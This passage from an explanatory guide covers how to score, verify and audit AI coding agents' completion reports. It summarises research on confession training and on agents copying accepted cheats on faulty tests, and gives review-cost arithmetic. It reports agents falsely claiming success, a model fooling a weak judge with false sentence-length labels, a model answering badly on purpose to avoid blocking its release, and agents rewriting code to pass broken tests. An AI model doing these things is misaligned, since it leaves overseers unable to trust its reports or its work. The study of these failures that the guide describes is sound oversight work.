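For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should respond "I don't know". At exactly 75%, both choices have the same expected score.

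Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, o4-mini scores −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5 Thinking Mini scores −56.

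The same arithmetic applies to the two coding agents from the discussion of autonomy ratings. The first had 82 successes and 18 false claims, and the second had 78 successes and stopped on the other 22 tasks. With a penalty of 3 points per false claim, the first agent scores 82 − 54 = 28, and the second still scores 78. An engineer can use this rule to choose between agents without training them.

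*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a penalty *L* for wrong answers creates the same incentive as a reward of *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know". A heavy penalty can therefore teach a model to give up, just as a high *h* can.

The 2026 paper also tested a simple precaution on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer trying to top an accuracy ranking would have a reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

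Completion claims are harder to score this way than factual answers. The rule assumes that the grader catches every error, which is the earlier inequality with *d* = 1 and *h* = 0. If the grader catches only half, a penalty of 3 makes admission pay below 50% confidence instead of 75%. To restore the threshold, the penalty has to be

*c* = 1/((1 − *t*)*d*) − 1,

which comes to 7 when the grader catches half of the false claims and 39 when it catches a tenth.

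A penalty of 39 would be impractical because graders also reject good work. If the grader wrongly rejected 5% of correct fixes, an agent whose work was always right would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 39 = −1 for reporting success. It would score better by falsely reporting failure. A developer with a weak grader should therefore improve the grader before raising the penalty. Even with a perfect grader, the threshold won't work as intended if the agent overestimates *q*, as the agents in the calibration experiments did.

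### A separate report that earns reward only for honesty

In all these schemes, an agent that admits failure gives up the reward for success. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove that conflict. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes their method, which works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the answer earns reward in the usual way for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
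2. A system message then asks for a second output, the confession.
3. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. That score affects only the confession. Nothing in it can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

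A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

The judge can still make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader gives it the better chance of earning reward. In the confession, the model could try to trick the judge, again with a 50% chance, or it could point to the line of code where it cheated. The judge can confirm the cheating much more easily when the model points it out, so an honest confession is probably more likely to earn reward.

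OpenAI tested this by training a model with a deliberately weak judge for both its main answers and its confessions. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, which helped it fool the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more honest until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

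In the main experiment, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and gave it tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions and had nothing to confess. If it had broken its instructions in 40% of cases (an invented figure), it would have failed to confess in 11% of those.

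Most of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession would therefore probably reveal that the payment agent had skipped a test, but not its belief that two identical orders must be an error. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, but training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say why.

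Barak and colleagues also showed a monitor the confessions, the model's written reasoning, or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though adding the confession sometimes helped. They concede that many of these tests suited confessions poorly, because the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer. A model may also answer the confession's questions honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about.

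Confessions train the same model that does the work, so they could in principle affect its performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model produces its main answer, so this training can't change how the model does the task.

Neither method stops an agent from cheating. OpenAI found that models sometimes admitted in a confession what they had hidden in the main answer, so an engineer who sees only the main answer could still read that the task is done. Her harness would have to request the confession and show it to her. If a developer lowered the main answer's score based on the confession, the model would again have a reason to hide its failures.

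### What agents learn from accepted cheats

As they work, agents can also learn what gets accepted, without further training. Teams of agents often share a record of earlier submissions. Vaid tested how that record affects agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6-luna. The tasks were ImpossibleBench problems with a faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

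When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The main cause was a sentence that Vaid had given only to the teams. It told them that a solution would be accepted if it got through the tests they could see, which implied that the grader would check nothing else. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

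When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't end it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

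A cheat marked as rejected no longer seems allowed, but agents can still see how it works. In these experiments, every honest solution failed the faulty test, while the rejected cheat gave agents working code that passed it. The labels still mattered, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

The timing of a warning made a large difference. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of the other agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

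The cheating also carried over to the next task. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But copying isn't limited to one company's models. An earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid mainly measured cheating in the code, so the results don't show how often an accepted false "done" leads other agents to write one.

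The precautions are easy enough to be worth taking anyway. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. If the engineer later finds that the payment fix never covered the mobile app, she should mark its acceptance as reversed and start the next job in a new conversation. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record might work better than labelling it, but Vaid leaves that to future research.

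## Deciding whether to accept the agent's report

The engineer now has the good report on the payment job. It starts with the untested mobile app and links its main results to the log. She can't tell from reading it whether those results are real, because an agent could write the same report without doing the work.

### Four steps

1. **Compare the report with the completion criteria.** She works from her own list and looks for conditions that the report leaves out. Conditions (a) and (c) have results for the website, and (b) is "not tested".
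2. **Confirm that the cited evidence exists.** She opens the log at lines 212–240 and looks for two charges from the old code and one from the new. She also checks that the three edited files really have changed.
3. **Rerun the decisive check in a clean environment.** The decisive check is the one most likely to change her decision, here the order with a slow provider. She runs it on a fresh copy of the version she would release, on a machine the agent hasn't used, because a fix can depend on a setting that exists only where the agent worked.
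4. **Accept, return or escalate.**

The second step takes a minute or two. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions with the code in 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes that wait for approval before they join a project). An automatic score flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. When the researchers sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand, the most common kind (45.4%) was a description that claimed a change the agent hadn't made. They suggest checking that the change isn't empty, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code, and that the description contains no leftover template text. The score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample and couldn't detect whether any test had run, so the 1.7% is not a false-claim rate.

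In the third step, she should count charges in the simulated provider's records rather than rely on the checkout page. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the bugs were in logic that the people didn't see.

| Decision | When to choose it | In the payment job |
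|---|---|---|
| Accept | The conditions hold and her own run agrees | Release the website fix, if it can go out without the app |
| Return | The agent could supply what is missing | Provide the signing key and ask for condition (b) |
| Escalate | Cited evidence doesn't exist, harm is continuing, or the decision isn't hers to make | Tell the head of payments if the log contains no slow-provider test |

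The reviewer can accept one part of a job and return another. But if the log lines cited in the report contain something entirely different from what it claims, she no longer has reason to believe its other claims. She should then keep the log and have someone check the whole job again, rather than just ask for a corrected report.

### When a review is worth its price

Suppose a colleague could review the fix before release for $100. The work is 85% likely to be right, as in the earlier example of a passed check. An undetected failure would cost $2,000 more than one found now, and the review would catch 60% of failures. On average, the review saves

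0.15 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $180,

so it is worth doing and leaves the shop $80 better off.

The 60% looks optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. Here is the same calculation with their catch rates.

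| Reviewer | Share of defects fixed | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 60% | $180 |
| Advanced programmers | 57% | $171 |
| All participants | 39% | $118 |
| Beginners | 17% | $50 |

A $100 review has to catch a third of failures to break even. The average participant barely catches that many, and beginners catch fewer. The table isn't reliable enough to budget from, because the groups were small (seven advanced programmers and six beginners) and the catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It does suggest choosing a reviewer for programming skill rather than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference.

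Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should keep looking. Let *q* be the chance that the work contains a defect, *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find one, *c* the minutes lost if it escapes, and *R* the minutes needed to repair it. If the chance of still not having found the defect falls exponentially with time, the best checking time is

*κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

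With *κ* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the threshold *q*† is about 0.85%. Work with a 15% chance of a defect is then worth about 14 minutes of checking, and work whose chance of a defect is below the threshold isn't worth checking.

In the model, while *q* is above the threshold, a better agent saves the reviewer time but just as many defects get through, because she sensibly checks less. Overestimating the agent also loses her much more time than underestimating it. At a 15% error rate, a reviewer who believes the agent errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per job on average, including the losses from escaped defects. One who believes that every job contains a defect loses only about 5 minutes. If the engineer doesn't know how good the agent is, she should lean towards suspicion.

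Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers that checked financial briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when they knew the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but those working to a deadline would probably also check less if they believed errors were rare.

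### When nobody can undo the action

If the payment fix fails, the shop can restore the old version. Refunds are harder to undo, and a wrong list of customers might cost $20,000. The same $100 review then saves $1,800 on average. More importantly, it still misses 40% of failures, which leaves a 6% chance of losing the $20,000.

A second review that catches 60% of what the first one missed would save 0.06 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $72 on the code, which is less than the review's price. It would save $720 on the refunds, so the second review is worth paying for on the refunds but not on the code.

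Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss could close the shop. The engineer should then limit the possible loss directly, for example by capping the total the agent can refund in a day.

Many tools have a person approve actions that are hard to undo. In Magentic-UI, for example, an agent uses a web browser and the user must approve any irreversible step. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this tool in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In one session, a participant ordering a pizza added two side dishes. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The engineer should therefore open the list in the payment system itself before approving the refunds.

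An approval step also does little if people approve the work without checking it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a scientific literature review tool with compulsory human checkpoints. After a short session with it, 34.9% of the 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking.

### Auditing a sample of reports

Nobody will follow all four steps for every small job. For the rest, the engineer can audit a random sample. Suppose the agent has reported success on several hundred jobs. She picks 60 at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no false claims. If the true false-claim rate were 5%, the chance of 60 clean results in a row would be

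0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

A sample this clean would be unlikely if the rate were 5% or higher, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. After *n* clean audits, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. It takes 299 clean audits to bring the limit down to 1%, and 352 to reach the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example. One false claim among the 60 would raise her limit to about 7.7%.

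A rate below 5% still allows up to 50 false reports in every thousand. The calculation also assumes that her audit catches every false claim it examines. If it catches only half, 60 clean results support a limit of about 10%. She also has to choose the jobs at random, rather than picking those that customers complained about or those that are quick to check.

The result applies only to the agent and the kind of work that she sampled. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the share of badly mismatched descriptions was 0.4% for the agent Devin and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Across types of work, it ranged from 1% for tests and documentation to 4% for routine maintenance. These agents date from 2025, but the differences between the rates matter more here than the rates themselves. An audit of one agent gives very little information about another. A new model version is effectively a different agent,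 even if the product keeps its name, and a change to the harness can matter as much.

A change in the mix of jobs is easier to miss. Suppose 95% of jobs are routine and have a false-claim rate of 1%, while the other 5% involve payments and have a rate of 20%. The overall rate is just under 2%. A sample of 60 would include about three payment jobs and could easily contain no false claims. If payment jobs then grow to half of the work, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, even though the agent's rate on each kind of job hasn't changed.

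The engineer should therefore sample each kind of work separately and start a new count whenever the model or harness changes. She should also keep auditing a few jobs every week, because the developer may not tell her about a change.

### How carefully people review agents' work

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete with it for their attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and that researchers have seen it in experts as well as novices. A busy engineer reviewing reports from a reliable agent fits this description fairly well.

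The best recent field evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from roughly 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

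The company did not reverse more of its changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors, or the human comments had never caught many. But He and colleagues warn that many defects and outages do not lead to reversals, so a fault like the one in the mobile app could last for months without raising the number of reversals.

Reviewers also become more likely to approve agents' work as they gain experience with it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.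 The agents may have improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable, but the study had no measure of code quality that could show whether they had.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers are more cautious with agents' changes. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that these changes tend to get more discussion and somewhat longer reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. Both patterns can be true, because a team can examine a smaller share of agents' changes but spend longer discussing the ones it does examine.

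Often the only person who checks an agent's work is the one who assigned it. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects merged on average 34.5% of agents' pull requests with no human review, slightly more than the 30.5% of people's. But only about a quarter of the agents' pull requests involved any human besides the person who had started the agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent-written pull requests that got a review, 58% were reviewed only by agents and 8% only by humans. Some people read code without leaving a comment, so these records understate human checking by an unknown amount.

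Practitioners describe themselves as stricter than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. An experiment with 385 participants, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), found no supported effect of labelling a proposed revision as AI-written or human-written, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was hard to follow. Asking the agent for a small, readable change may therefore improve the review more than reminding the reviewer that an AI wrote it.

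Reviewers may be more attentive after a recent failure, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These samples are too small to base a policy on. A team could measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally planting a known defect and counting how many of them find it, as long as someone removes the defect before release.

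### Whether a confident report makes reviewers less careful

The confidence an agent expresses in its report probably affects how confident readers are in their own judgement, although most of the experiments used questions and answers instead of code. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes one by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it.

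Simply having an answer available seems to affect people's judgment. Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), faulty advice made people less accurate than having no assistant, while consulting the assistant made them more confident. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong advice nearly stopped people from answering "I don't know".

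Showing people the AI's doubts doesn't reliably fix this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less sure of themselves but no more likely to agree with the AI. Scores for each step of the reasoning led them to look things up less often, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. Highlighting individual doubtful words made them agree with the AI more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

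A well-organised report carries a similar risk. In the last of their three studies, with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were hardly more accurate, and they felt surer of the agent when they missed one. Dissanayake and colleagues saw the same overconfidence. Their participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the hidden defect.

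None of these experiments gave reviewers the same code with a confident report and with a cautious one, the comparison the engineer would most like to see. Until somebody runs it, she can protect herself with little effort by rerunning the decisive check before she reads the agent's confidence figure. The good report on the payment job is also laid out much like that display, so she shouldn't assume it is true because it is easy to read.

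### Who answers for a false report that someone accepted

Suppose she accepts the poor report, with its false "all tests pass", and the app keeps charging customers twice. They will want their money back from the shop, which is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

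A person who passes on a false report can also be responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer in New York relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the decisions after others had questioned them. Lawyers owe courts special duties that the engineer doesn't owe her customers, but she could easily make the same mistake by asking the agent whether its report is true and relying on the answer, which is itself an unchecked report.

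The shop's chance of recovering its losses from the agent's developer depends largely on the contract and on what the developer promised. The completion report and log would be important evidence. If the agent reported a test that doesn't appear in the log, the shop can at least point to a specific fault in the product. Its complaint is much weaker if the agent reported that nobody had tested the app and the engineer released it anyway. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to want honest reports, and delegators have a reason to keep the logs.

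Within a company, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for an agent's code. Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of practitioners would pause the review of an AI-written change because its ownership was unclear, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* gives a reason for the confusion. If the agent counts as the author, the engineer who started it is an independent reviewer, but if the agent is a tool, she is reviewing her own work and nobody else has looked at it.

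For anything that matters, the second reading is safer. Before the job starts, the shop should name the person who accepts the work, and it should have someone else review it. The reviewer can fairly be held responsible for skipping a step, such as never opening the log, but management is responsible for whether there was time to open it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, but a firm that doubles each reviewer's load may well get shorter reviews that miss defects.
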